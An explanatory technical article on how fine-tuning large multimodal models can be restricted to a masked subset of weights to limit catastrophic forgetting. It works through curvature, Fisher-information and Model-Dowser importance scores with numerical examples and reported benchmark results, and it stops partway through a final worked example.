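# Restricting fine-tuning to a small set of parameters to limit forgetting in large multimodal models

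## Fine-tuning, forgetting and update masks

A large multimodal model, such as LLaVA, NVILA or Qwen2.5-VL, is a language model joined to an image encoder so that it can give text answers about pictures. Developers train it on very large, mixed collections of images and text, after which it can caption photographs, read signs and answer general questions about a scene. It may still do poorly at a specialised job, such as counting objects or answering questions about medical scans. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, a much shorter round of further training on examples of that job. The model improves at the new task but often gets worse, sometimes drastically, at things it could do before. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting.

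Some methods try to limit forgetting by training only a chosen fraction of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and leaving the rest unchanged. An update mask is the table of ones and zeros that marks which weights may change, and methods differ in how they fill it in. Evidence that masks reduce forgetting doesn't establish that a carefully chosen mask works better than a cruder restraint, such as training in smaller steps.

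### The parts of the model

*How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) studies models with three parts. An image encoder turns a picture into a sequence of vectors, called visual tokens. A connector, often called a projector, converts each visual token to the vector length that the language decoder uses. The decoder takes in the visual tokens and the tokens of the written question (words or pieces of words), and produces its answer one token at a time. Most fine-tuning experiments train some or all of the decoder and leave the image encoder unchanged.

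The decoder is a stack of identically designed layers, 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 28 in NVILA-Lite-2B. Each layer contains two blocks, and nearly all the relevant weights are in seven matrices inside those blocks.

The first block is self-attention, which moves information between tokens. Three matrices turn each token's vector x into a query, a key and a value. The block compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens available to it, and the softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to one. The block then uses these weights to add the values together. This lets a word in the question "what colour is the bus?" draw on the visual tokens that cover the bus. A fourth matrix, the output matrix, converts the weighted sum back to the decoder's ordinary vector length.

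The second block, the feed-forward network, works on each token separately:

feed-forward(x) = down( SiLU(gate(x)) × up(x) )

Here gate, up and down are the three remaining matrices. SiLU is a smooth function that shrinks negative numbers almost to zero, and the multiplication is entry by entry. Gate and up together detect features in the input, and down converts the result back to a vector of the ordinary length.

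Each block adds its result to a running vector, so the final vector is the starting one plus all the blocks' results. A layer writes to this vector only through its output matrix and its down matrix. Because later layers read from the same vector, a mask that keeps their weights fixed does not keep their inputs fixed. If training changes a weight in layer 5, every later layer receives a different input, including layers whose own weights have not changed.

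### From a gradient step to a masked step

Training compares the model's output with the correct answer and computes a loss, which is high when the model gave the correct answer a low probability. The gradient then gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A training step moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

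The learning rate sets the size of the step. The masked version has one extra factor, and it appears in the same form in a survey by Huang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping Yourself is Important in Downstream Tuning Multimodal Large Language Model*, and in a masking method by Hwang, Nguyen and Kim (2026), in *Model-Dowser*:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × (mask × gradient)

This example uses three weights and a learning rate of 0.1. That rate is far larger than in practice (Hwang and colleagues used 0.00002), but it makes the arithmetic easy.

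| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old value | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.30 |
| Gradient | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Value after an ordinary step | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.25 |
| Mask | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Value after a masked step | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.25 |

The mask lets two of the three weights change, so the update ratio is two thirds and the sparsity, the fraction left alone, is one third. To a first approximation, a step lowers the loss by the learning rate times the sum of the squared gradients of the weights it changes. The masked step lowers the loss by only 0.125, compared with 0.525 for the ordinary step, because the mask happens to block the weight with the steepest gradient. Later steps may make up the difference through the other two weights. Most methods decide which weights to block by giving each one an importance score, an estimate of how much changing it would matter.

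An update ratio is hard to interpret without knowing which weights it is a fraction of. In one set of runs, Hwang and colleagues trained the last 20 of NVILA-Lite-2B's 28 decoder layers with an update ratio of 0.1. The ratio applied to the 1.4 billion weights in those 20 layers, so 143 million weights could change, or about 7% of the model's roughly 2 billion.

A mask also does not necessarily reduce the resources needed for training. In Hwang and colleagues' method, the mask is meant to protect what the model can already do, and memory use grows with the number of trainable weights, just as in standard fine-tuning.

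### How a masked weight can move anyway

The masked rule above describes the simplest kind of training. In practice, most engineers use an optimiser, a procedure that adjusts the raw gradient step. AdamW, a common one, adds two things that can change parameters the mask is meant to freeze.

One is weight decay, which shrinks every weight at every step, regardless of its gradient. PyTorch's *AdamW* has a default decay coefficient of 0.01. With that setting and the example's learning rate of 0.1, weight 1 would shrink from 0.80 to 0.7992 in one step and to about 0.72 after a hundred, even though its masked gradient was always zero.

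Weight decay can change parameters even when their gradients are set to zero, as happened in a training run of a text-only model described in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026). They added 32,000 tokens for Indian languages to an existing model's vocabulary and meant to train only the new entries. They set the gradients of the old entries to zero, but weight decay still moved those entries by about 4% over 8,000 steps. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the sensible continuation of a passage, fell from 71.5% to 34.0% during this stage of training; guessing gives 25%. Raj and colleagues attribute the fall to the drift. Some of it may have another cause, since they also found that training the new entries on Indian-language text alone could disturb the model's English even when the rest of the network was properly frozen. They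 fixed the drift by copying the old entries before each step and restoring them immediately afterwards, with a check that every bit matched.

Momentum can also change masked weights. AdamW updates each weight using a running average of its past gradients, and by default 90% of that average carries over from one step to the next. If a mask starts zeroing a weight's gradient partway through training, the remaining average continues to change the weight for some time. A weight masked from the first step has no accumulated average, so momentum is a concern mainly for methods that change the mask during training.

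In PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, an optimiser skips a weight matrix that has no gradient, but it still takes a step when the gradient is zero, so weight decay and momentum can change the blocked weights. The skip applies only to a whole matrix, so it cannot protect individual entries within one. The safe course is to apply the mask to the finished step, including decay and momentum, or to restore the blocked weights afterwards, as Raj and colleagues did.

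### Other ways to limit forgetting

Masking is related to several older methods. Replay mixes examples from earlier training into the new data, so it requires those examples to have been kept, while masking needs none of them. Penalty methods such as elastic weight consolidation let every weight change but add to the loss when important ones do, whereas a mask keeps the weights outside the chosen set fixed. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains two small matrices and adds their product to a frozen weight matrix, so it trains few parameters but can change every entry of the combined matrix. Post-training merging, which Huang and colleagues class with masking as a form of selective tuning, trains without a mask and then returns some weights to their original values.

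### What counts as forgetting

In *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) trace the idea of catastrophic forgetting to McCloskey and Cohen, who showed that networks trained on one task after another tend to lose the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues define forgetting over a series of tasks as the average drop in performance on the earlier tasks, measured from when the model learned each one to the end of all training. For a single round of fine-tuning, this is the drop in scores on tests of prior abilities from before fine-tuning to after. Huang and colleagues express the drop as a share of the starting score.

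In one run, Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the last 20 layers of NVILA-Lite-2B on image captions with no mask. The model's score on TextVQA, a test of reading text in pictures, fell from 70.8 to 8.1, a relative loss of 89%. On OCR-VQA, which also involves reading, its score fell from 69.4 to 65.1, a relative loss of 6%. Neither definition sets a size at which forgetting becomes catastrophic, and an average over several tests can hide large differences between them.

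In an early study of forgetting in multimodal models, *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the July 2023 version of LLaVA on one image-labelling dataset at a time. The four datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour pictures in 10 and 100 classes), and *mini*Imagenet (photographs in 100 finer classes, many of them dog breeds). After each run, they asked the model to label pictures from all four datasets and used GPT-3.5 to mark the answers. The table gives the percentage correct for the 7-billion-parameter model after three passes of LoRA training, which also updated the connector.

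| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | *mini*Imagenet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 57.0 | 56.7 | 34.5 | 14.1 |
| After training on MNIST | 99.7 | 7.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| After training on CIFAR-10 | 2.8 | 94.6 | 3.1 | 17.9 |
| After training on CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 92.2 | 14.1 |
| After training on *mini*Imagenet | 0.2 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 95.3 |

When shown an aeroplane, the model trained on digits output "The airplane is 8." The model trained on CIFAR-10, which has a class for dogs but none for breeds, labelled 95% of French bulldogs "dog" and 75% of aircraft carriers "ship". This model still recognised roughly what was in each picture, but its wrong answers were labels from its tuning data.

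Zhai and colleagues also scored answers more leniently, by choosing the permitted label closest in meaning to the model's answer, so that "The airplane is 8." counts as "airplane". With this method, the model trained on digits scored 62% on CIFAR-10, compared with 68% before fine-tuning, so most of its drop from 56.7% to 7.0% under the stricter scoring was due to the form of its answers. But after training on CIFAR-10, the score on CIFAR-100 fell from 45% to 6% even with lenient scoring.

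Fine-tuning on one dataset sometimes improved accuracy on others. When Zhai and colleagues trained only the connector, one pass over CIFAR-10 raised accuracy on *mini*Imagenet from 14% to 35%. They attributed the gain to a better match between visual and textual features. After two more passes, accuracy fell to 31%. The first pass over CIFAR-10 also lowered accuracy on MNIST from 57% to 20%.

### The usual test

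Later work mostly uses captions and questions instead of labelling. Researchers typically fine-tune the model on one dataset from the first group below, then re-test it on every dataset in the second. The sample questions are from Huang and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Role | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| COCO-Caption | New task | A one-sentence caption for an everyday scene |
| Flickr30k | New task | A caption for a photograph of everyday activity |
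| IconQA | New task | A multiple-choice answer about an abstract diagram ("How many balls are there?") |
| ImageNet-R | New task | The name of an object shown in a painting, cartoon or sketch |
| OKVQA | Prior ability | An answer that needs knowledge from outside the picture ("What place is this?") |
| TextVQA | Prior ability | An answer that depends on reading text in a scene |
| GQA | Prior ability | An answer about objects, their attributes and their relations ("Is the snow bright?") |
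| OCR-VQA | Prior ability | An answer that depends on recognising printed text ("Who wrote this book?") |

Hwang and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples from each new task, going through them five times. They also re-tested on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, in English and Chinese. Which tasks count as new and which as prior abilities is a matter of convention, and Huang and colleagues count COCO-Caption among the prior abilities.

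Captions receive a CIDEr score, which measures how closely their wording matches captions people wrote for the same picture and can exceed 100. The other tests count correct answers. The four prior-ability tests in the table all require a word or a short phrase, so they are sensitive to the same answer-format problem that Zhai and colleagues encountered. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the last 20 layers of NVILA-Lite-2B on IconQA without a mask, TextVQA and GQA both fell to 0.0, while English MMBench fell only from 78.1 to 78.0. A model that could no longer interpret images or had lost its general knowledge would be unlikely to keep its MMBench score. It more likely learned to answer every question as though it were multiple choice.

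To sum up a run in one number, many papers use the H-score, the harmonic mean of the prior-ability average P and the new-task score N:

H = 2 × P × N / (P + N)

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a high score on the new task cannot make up for a collapse elsewhere. In Hwang and colleagues' ImageNet-R results, NVILA-Lite-2B had a P of 62.3 and an N of 22.2 before fine-tuning, which gives a plain average of 42.2 and an H-score of 32.7. After they fine-tuned all 28 decoder layers without a mask, P fell to 13.8 and N rose to 92.3. The plain average rose to 53.1, but the H-score fell to 24.0. However, the H-score treats P and N as if they shared a scale, which is doubtful when N is a CIDEr score.

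## Two meanings of a sensitive parameter

Papers often describe a weight with a high importance score as "sensitive", but the word has two meanings that lead to opposite masks. It can mean that the new task's loss is sensitive to the weight, so training should change it, or that the model's prior abilities are sensitive to the weight, so training should leave it alone. Zhang, Janson and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming Generic Knowledge Loss with Selective Parameter Update*, contrast older methods, which score weights after a task to decide which ones to protect, with their own, which scores weights before a new task to decide which ones to update. *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* (2025) lists both uses for a single statistic, the Fisher information.

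Both meanings have exact definitions. Let the new loss be the average loss on the new task's examples, and the old loss the average loss on data that exercises prior abilities. For weight i, at its value before fine-tuning:

new-task sensitivity = | ∂(new loss) / ∂wᵢ |

prior-ability sensitivity = ∂²(old loss) / ∂wᵢ²

A weight's sensitivity for the new task is the slope of the new loss, or how fast that loss changes as the weight moves. Its sensitivity for prior abilities is the curvature of the old loss, or how fast the slope of that loss changes as the weight moves. Because the two measures describe different losses, one weight can score high on both. For example, a weight with a new-task gradient of 10 and an old-task curvature of 8 is an obvious candidate for both updating and freezing.

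Such conflicts are probably common. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) measured how much pairs of tasks relied on the same weights. Their tasks were versions of MNIST digit recognition with the pixels shuffled. When only a small central square was shuffled, the tasks shared weights throughout the network. When almost the whole picture was shuffled, the tasks relied on different weights in the early layers but still shared weights in the layers near the output.

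### What a change costs

The reason for using curvature comes from the Taylor expansion, a standard way of approximating a function near a known point. Write dᵢ for the change to weight i and sᵢ for the slope of the old loss with respect to that weight. For small changes,

rise in old loss ≈ Σᵢ sᵢ dᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ dᵢ dⱼ

The numbers Hᵢⱼ form the Hessian matrix, which has one entry for every pair of weights. A diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ is the curvature for weight i alone. An off-diagonal entry measures how much changing one weight changes the slope for another.

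If earlier training brought the old loss to a minimum, every slope sᵢ is zero, since otherwise a small change in the right direction would lower the loss further. The first-order sum then vanishes and only the curvature part remains. The full Hessian is far too large to compute: for the 1.4 billion candidate weights in the NVILA run described earlier, it would have about two billion billion entries. Most methods therefore keep only the diagonal, hᵢ = Hᵢᵢ, which leaves

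forgetting cost ≈ ½ Σᵢ hᵢ dᵢ²

A weight with a curvature of 8 adds 1 to the old loss if it moves by 0.5, and 4 if it moves by 1.

The new loss behaves differently. The model has not yet learned the new task, so the slopes of this loss are not zero and the first-order term dominates at the start. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the same division, with the first-order term representing adaptation and the second-order term representing forgetting.

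### An example with four weights

Suppose a model has four weights and takes one plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1. The first-order gain (the estimated fall in the new loss) is the learning rate times the squared gradient.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New-task gradient | 10 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Old-task curvature | 8 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Size of change | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
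| First-order gain | 10 | 6.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Forgetting cost | 4 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.005 |

Updating all four weights gives a gain of 16.9 and damage of 4.505. A mask that updates only the two weights with the largest gradients, A and B, keeps nearly all of both, with a gain of 16.4 and damage of 4.32. A mask that updates only the two weights with the lowest curvatures, B and D, reduces the gain to 6.5 and the damage to 0.325.

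The gain differs between these masks, so it is fairer to compare forgetting at the same gain. Gain is proportional to the learning rate, and forgetting to its square. With a learning rate of about 0.038, updating all four weights gives a gain of 6.5 and forgetting of 0.67. For the same gain, updating only A and B gives forgetting of 0.68, slightly more than with no mask. The low-curvature mask still does better, at 0.325, though lowering the learning rate without a mask already removes most of the original forgetting.

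For a plain gradient step, the gain per unit of forgetting is 2 / (learning rate × curvature). The gradient cancels because a steeper gradient makes a weight more useful to move but also moves it further, which causes more forgetting. The ranking therefore depends only on curvature, and B and D tie for first.

The Adam optimiser, of which AdamW is a variant, instead divides the running average of a weight's gradients by the square root of the running average of their squares. If the gradients are steady, this ratio is close to plus or minus one, so every weight moves by about the learning rate, however steep its gradient. In the idealised version, a sign step, all four weights move by exactly 0.1.

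| Weights updated | Gain, plain step | Cost, plain step | Gain, sign step | Cost, sign step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 16.9 | 4.505 | 2.1 | 0.095 |
| A and B | 16.4 | 4.32 | 1.8 | 0.045 |
| B and D | 6.5 | 0.325 | 0.9 | 0.010 |

Under the sign step, the most damaging weight is C, with damage of 0.045, while under the plain step it was A. The gain per unit of damage now depends on the gradient divided by the curvature, so A overtakes D. Choosing the weights with the largest gradients also becomes reasonable. For a gain of 0.9, updating A and B causes damage of 0.011, close to the 0.010 for B and D and well below the 0.017 for all four. A mask designed for one kind of step may therefore work poorly with the other.

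A mask uses this information crudely, since each weight either takes its full step or stays still. *CGaLore* (2026), which concerns speech recognition models, derives the direction that best fits the new task for a limited quadratic rise in the old loss. This direction is the new-task gradient multiplied by the inverse of the old-task Hessian. If the Hessian is diagonal, this amounts to dividing each weight's gradient by its curvature. Applied to the four weights, this rule reaches a gain of 6.5 while raising the old loss by 0.27. It moves all four weights, but B furthest and C hardly at all.

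### Fisher information as a substitute for curvature

Second derivatives are awkward to compute in a large network, so many methods use the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix instead. For weight i, this is

Fᵢ = average of ( ∂ log p(y | x) / ∂wᵢ )²

where x is an input, p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y, and the average runs over inputs and over answers drawn from the model's own predictions. Fᵢ is large when a small change in the weight shifts the model's predictions a lot. Kirkpatrick and colleagues give three reasons for using it: near a minimum it matches the second derivative of the loss, it needs only first derivatives, and it is never negative.

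The Fisher information squares each example's gradient before averaging, because gradients with opposite signs would otherwise cancel. If a weight's gradient is +3 on one example and −3 on another, the average gradient is 0 but the average squared gradient is 9. At a minimum of the loss, the average gradient is zero for every weight, so it can't rank them, but the Fisher information still can.

The empirical Fisher, a version that takes less compute, uses the correct answers in the dataset instead of answers drawn from the model. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) demonstrates a weakness of this version in the last layer of a classifier. The gradient there contains the factor (p − 1), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class, so the squared gradient is close to zero when the model is both right and confident. The squared factor is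 0.16 at p = 0.6 and 0.0001 at p = 0.99. The weights that produce the model's most confident correct answers can therefore look unimportant.

Even a well-estimated Fisher matrix measures forgetting only indirectly. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) explains that the quadratic formula approximates the actual rise in the old loss when it uses the true Hessian, but measures a surrogate for damage when it uses a Fisher matrix. Still, the surrogate tracks forgetting. In language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, *MixSD* (2026) found correlations of 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57, respectively, between forgetting and how strongly the fine-tuning update pointed along high-Fisher directions. The size of the update was a much weaker predictor.

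### From pruning to protection

The curvature formula began as a way to choose which weights to delete. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990) used it to shrink a network that read handwritten postcodes. Deleting a weight means changing it by −w, so the formula gives each weight a "saliency" of ½hw². Deleting the least salient weights first raised the training error much less than deleting the smallest weights first. Deleting weights at random raised the error too much to plot on the same graph.

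By their formula, if all curvatures were equal, deleting the smallest weights would increase the loss least. But fine-tuning moves weights by small amounts and doesn't set them to zero, so the w² in the saliency does not carry over. Deleting a small weight with a high curvature adds little to the loss, but moving it by a given amount may still add a lot.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues turned the formula from deletion to protection in elastic weight consolidation. While a network learns task B, their method adds a penalty for moving away from the weights it had after task A:

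total loss = loss on B + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ,A)²

Here wᵢ,A is the weight's value after task A, Fᵢ is computed from task A's data, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Each weight's penalty is λ times the estimated increase in task A's loss from changing that weight. On the shuffled digits, performance on the old task fell quickly under ordinary training. Penalising changes to every weight equally preserved much of that performance but left the network too little freedom to learn the new task. With the Fisher-weighted penalty, the network could learn the new task while retaining the old one. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) later obtained a similar benefit over equal protection by using the running average of squared gradients that optimisers such as Adam already keep.

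Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested the scores by adding random noise to the weights of a network that had learned an Atari game. Noise concentrated on low-Fisher weights did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the scores were informative. They then restricted the noise to changes that should have had no effect according to the Fisher information, but these did as much damage as the noise concentrated on low-Fisher weights. They concluded that the method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant. This matters for any mask that freezes the high-scoring weights, because training then changes only the low-scoring ones. Hwang and colleagues build a mask of this kind, freezing the weights to which the model's outputs respond most, though their score avoids second derivatives to save computation.

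### Early masks for the new task

The first masks to use Fisher information for fine-tuning did the reverse. In *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, Sung, Nair and Raffel (2021) computed Fisher information on the new task's examples and updated only the weights with the highest values. Their method, FISH Mask, was meant to save storage and communication, since a fine-tuned copy could be stored or sent as just the changed weights and their positions.

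Sung and colleagues tested their Fisher-based mask on BERT-large, a text model with 330 million parameters, using the GLUE collection of language tasks. Updating 0.5% of the model's weights gave an average score of 82.6, against 82.5 for full fine-tuning and 76.8 for a random mask of the same size. Just 32 examples were enough to compute a good mask, and the true and empirical Fisher gave the same average. The comparison with random selection is strong evidence that the scores found weights useful for the new task. Sung and colleagues did not re-test the model's prior abilities, so the results do not show how much it forgot.

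*Gradient-based Parameter Selection for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2023) applied a similar idea to image models. For each neuron, its method, GPS, updates only the incoming weights with the largest gradients, often just one. Choosing the largest gradients across the whole network instead would have concentrated the updates in the top layers. Over 24 image-classification tasks, GPS updated 0.36% of the model's weights and averaged 78.6% accuracy, compared with 70.4% for full fine-tuning.

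Most of GPS's advantage over full fine-tuning may come from updating few weights and spreading them across neurons. On the five fine-grained recognition tasks where Zhang and colleagues compared selection rules, GPS averaged 91.4%, compared with 90.8% for updating random weights within each neuron and 88.5% for full fine-tuning. Their theoretical argument assumes that the weights with the largest gradients would change most during training, but they trained with Adam, which largely removes that connection. Like FISH Mask, GPS was designed to improve accuracy on new tasks, and its experiments did not measure forgetting.

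Zhang, Janson and colleagues did measure it in their selective parameter update method, SPU. They worked with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. SPU considered only the weights in the first matrix of each feed-forward block, about a third of the model, and updated the 10% of those weights with the largest average gradients on the new task. To justify ranking weights by gradient, they imagine changing each weight by a fixed amount, which corresponds to the sign step in the four-weight example.

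SPU scores a weight by the absolute value of its average gradient, whereas FISH Mask uses the average of its squared gradients. A weight with gradients of +3 and −3 on two examples scores 0 under SPU and 9 under FISH Mask. SPU therefore favours weights whose gradients have a consistent sign across the new examples.

Zhang and colleagues split each of six image datasets into ten tasks and trained on them in turn, mixing in some stored examples from earlier tasks. They measured prior abilities by accuracy on ImageNet, a broad set of labelled photographs. That accuracy was 63.55% before this training.

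| Weights updated | Average gain on the new datasets | Average loss on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All, with the same replay of stored examples | 18.48 | 17.56 |
| Random 10% of candidates | 17.73 | 0.04 |
| 10% with the largest gradients (SPU) | 21.34 | 0.94 |

Almost all the protection came from updating so few weights, regardless of which ones were chosen. Compared with a random mask, choosing weights by gradient scored 3.6 points higher on the new datasets and 0.9 points lower on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues argue that changing the selected weights interferes least with other tasks, but the random mask interfered less. Their results fit the view that a new-task score finds weights that are good for learning but is not especially likely to find weights that are safe to change.

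Newer methods use these statistics at more than one point in training. *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracks how the Fisher information changes as training proceeds, to decide which groups of weights still need tuning and when to freeze them. In a post-training merging method for multimodal models, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Mixing for MLLM Adaptation*, combine both meanings of sensitivity in one score:

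½ (new-task curvature − α × old-task curvature) × (total change)²

The number α sets how much prior abilities count in each weight's score, and the method returns the lowest-scoring weights to their original values. The method measures new-task sensitivity by curvature rather than slope because it does so after fine-tuning, when the new-task loss should be near a minimum.

### A test on a multimodal model

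Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024) compared selection rules directly in *Learn from Downstream and Be Yourself in Multimodal Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, which introduced a masking method called SPIDER. They fine-tuned VILA1.5-3B on Flickr30k captions, training the connector and the last two decoder layers. The masks let about half of the weights in those parts change. They measured prior abilities by the average score on the four tests listed earlier.

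| Weights updated | Prior abilities | Flickr30k | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 61.39 | 55.43 | 58.26 |
| All candidates (full fine-tuning) | 47.04 | 66.68 | 55.16 |
| Largest gradients | 47.02 | 67.60 | 55.46 |
| Random half | 51.68 | 70.15 | 59.52 |
| Smallest magnitudes | 52.47 | 70.28 | 60.08 |
| Gradient rank above magnitude rank | 52.68 | 73.43 | 61.35 |

Updating the half with the largest gradients damaged prior abilities as much as updating everything. The plain-step example shows the same pattern, with A and B accounting for 96% of the total forgetting. The largest-gradient mask also did worse than the random one on the new task, which the first-order argument does not predict. However, that argument concerns the loss on the training examples, while the table shows caption scores on test pictures. Full fine-tuning also did worse than the random half on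 both measures, so heavier training seems to have made the captions worse in this setup.

The rule with the best H-score ranks the weights by gradient and by magnitude, then updates those that rank higher by gradient than by magnitude. It uses both meanings of sensitivity, with magnitude as a rough proxy for a weight's importance to prior abilities. It beats updating a random half of the weights by 1.0 point on prior abilities and 3.3 on captions. The smallest-magnitude mask beats the random half by only 0.8 points on prior abilities and 0.1 on captions, which is weak evidence without repeated runs.

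The random baseline may not use a fixed mask. Its scores match, to two decimal places, those that Huang and colleagues report elsewhere for Half Fine-Tuning, which picks a new random half of the parameter blocks at every step. If both sets of scores come from the same run, the comparison does not separate the effect of which weights are trained from the effect of changing the mask during training.

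Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on COCO-Caption, and the selection rules ranked in the same order, with H-scores from 65.93 for the largest gradients to 70.60 for the combined rule. But the model scored 78.19 before fine-tuning. It already captioned these pictures well, so fine-tuning with any of the masks in the comparison lowered its H-score.

### When the approximation fails

The forgetting formula assumes that the old model is at a minimum of the old loss. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) and *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) both defend this assumption for pretrained models, arguing that long training leaves little slope. The assumption is less safe for abilities that a model has only partly learned. In a small image network with half-learned tasks, *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) attributes 57% of the damage to the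 slope term that the formula drops, but with frozen pretrained features, the damage came mostly from curvature.

A large multimodal model can be near a minimum of the loss on its whole training mixture without being at a minimum for every benchmark. For example, Zhai and colleagues saw a gain on *mini*Imagenet after training the connector on CIFAR-10. If the model had been at a minimum for *mini*Imagenet, no small change could have lowered its loss on that test. Under a curvature score, every change counts as harmless or harmful, so the score cannot identify changes that would improve a prior ability.

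The formula is also reliable only when the total change is small. Ten identical steps move a weight ten times as far as one step, so the formula predicts a hundred times as much damage, and the curvature itself may change over the longer distance. Le Cun and colleagues found that their predicted error matched the actual error only until they had deleted about 800 weights, roughly 30% of the network. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* found a similar problem in its image network. When forgetting was fast, a forecast from the curvature at the starting point had a correlation of only 0.19 with the actual damage, possibly because the curvature changed quickly as the weights moved.

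Using only the diagonal also assumes that weights act independently. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, found large off-diagonal entries in the Hessian of every problem they studied. In a nine-weight network that had learned the exclusive-or function, Optimal Brain Damage deleted the wrong weight, and further training could not repair the error. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the full Hessian and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each deletion.

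Such compensation is a particular problem for masks. Suppose two weights each have a curvature of 2 and the off-diagonal entry linking them is −1.9. The diagonal formula predicts that raising both by 1 will increase the loss on the old task by 2. The full quadratic formula gives an increase of only ½ × (2 + 2 − 3.8) = 0.1, because the two changes nearly cancel. If a mask freezes one of the weights and the other still rises by 1, the loss increases by 1. Freezing the weight has then made forgetting ten times worse, and no score that treats the weights separately could have predicted it.

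## Importance scores computed before training

Two methods from 2026, Model-Dowser and AWARe, score weights or neurons one at a time, despite the limits of doing so. Both compute their scores on the original model and fix the mask before using the new task's examples. The mask can protect prior abilities and be reused for many new tasks, but it doesn't account for which weights each new task needs. Both methods build on research into compressing language models, which aims to delete or round weights without changing the model's output much.

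### Scores borrowed from compression

Pruning deletes weights by setting them to zero. The simplest rule deletes the smallest ones, and Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, explain how it can go wrong. Suppose a neuron computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and w₁ is the smaller weight. If x₁ is usually much larger than x₂, deleting w₂ changes y less than deleting w₁. Their method, Wanda, therefore scores each weight by

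Wanda score = | weight | × norm of the input it multiplies

Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the norm of its input. The norm is the square root of the sum of the input's squared values over every token in a calibration set, a small sample of inputs run through the model. Sun and colleagues used 128 text sequences. The square of the score is the total squared error that deleting the weight would cause in its neuron's output, so Wanda is close to Optimal Brain Damage applied to one neuron at a time. When Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights of LLaMA-7B, a text model, its average accuracy on seven language tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda and to 46.9% with deletion of the smallest weights.

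Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits, is a closer parallel to fine-tuning because it changes weights slightly instead of deleting them. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) rounded the weights of OPT-6.7B, another text model, to 3 bits. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.86 to 23.54. They then kept 1% of the input channels (the sets of weights in a matrix that multiply the same input) at full precision. Perplexity fell to 11.39 when they chose the channels with the largest activations, the values that pass through the network, but only to 22.37 when they chose those with the largest weights. A random choice gave 24.23. For small changes, the size of a weight's input was therefore a much better guide to the damage than the size of the weight itself.

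### Model-Dowser's score

Hwang and colleagues start from a single weight matrix W with inputs h and outputs z, so that zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼhⱼ. Let f be the vector that the whole model finally outputs, and let Jᵢ be the vector of derivatives of f with respect to zᵢ. These derivative vectors are the columns of the Jacobian matrix. If Wᵢⱼ changes by a small amount d:

1. Output zᵢ changes by d × hⱼ, and the matrix's other outputs stay the same.
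2. To a first approximation, f changes by Jᵢ × d × hⱼ.
3. The length of that change is ‖Jᵢ‖ × |d| × |hⱼ|.

Before training, nobody knows how far each weight will move. Hwang and colleagues put the weight's own size in place of d:

score of Wᵢⱼ = ‖Jᵢ‖ × |Wᵢⱼ| × |hⱼ|

This score is Wanda's product of weight and input, multiplied by ‖Jᵢ‖, the sensitivity of the model's output to the neuron. Model-Dowser needs this factor because it compares weights across neurons, whereas Wanda compares only weights that feed the same neuron and therefore share one value of ‖Jᵢ‖.

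The Model-Dowser score is also closely related to the curvature formula. If the old loss is half the squared distance between the model's new and original outputs, its curvature for Wᵢⱼ on a given input is ‖Jᵢ‖²hⱼ². The weight's Optimal Brain Damage saliency is therefore half the square of its Model-Dowser score. This loss counts changes in all output entries equally, whether or not they would change the model's answer.

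An example layer has two inputs, 1 and 4, and two outputs. J₁ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and J₂ is (1, 0), which has length 1.

| | W₁₁ | W₁₂ | W₂₁ | W₂₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.9 | 0.7 |
| Input | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
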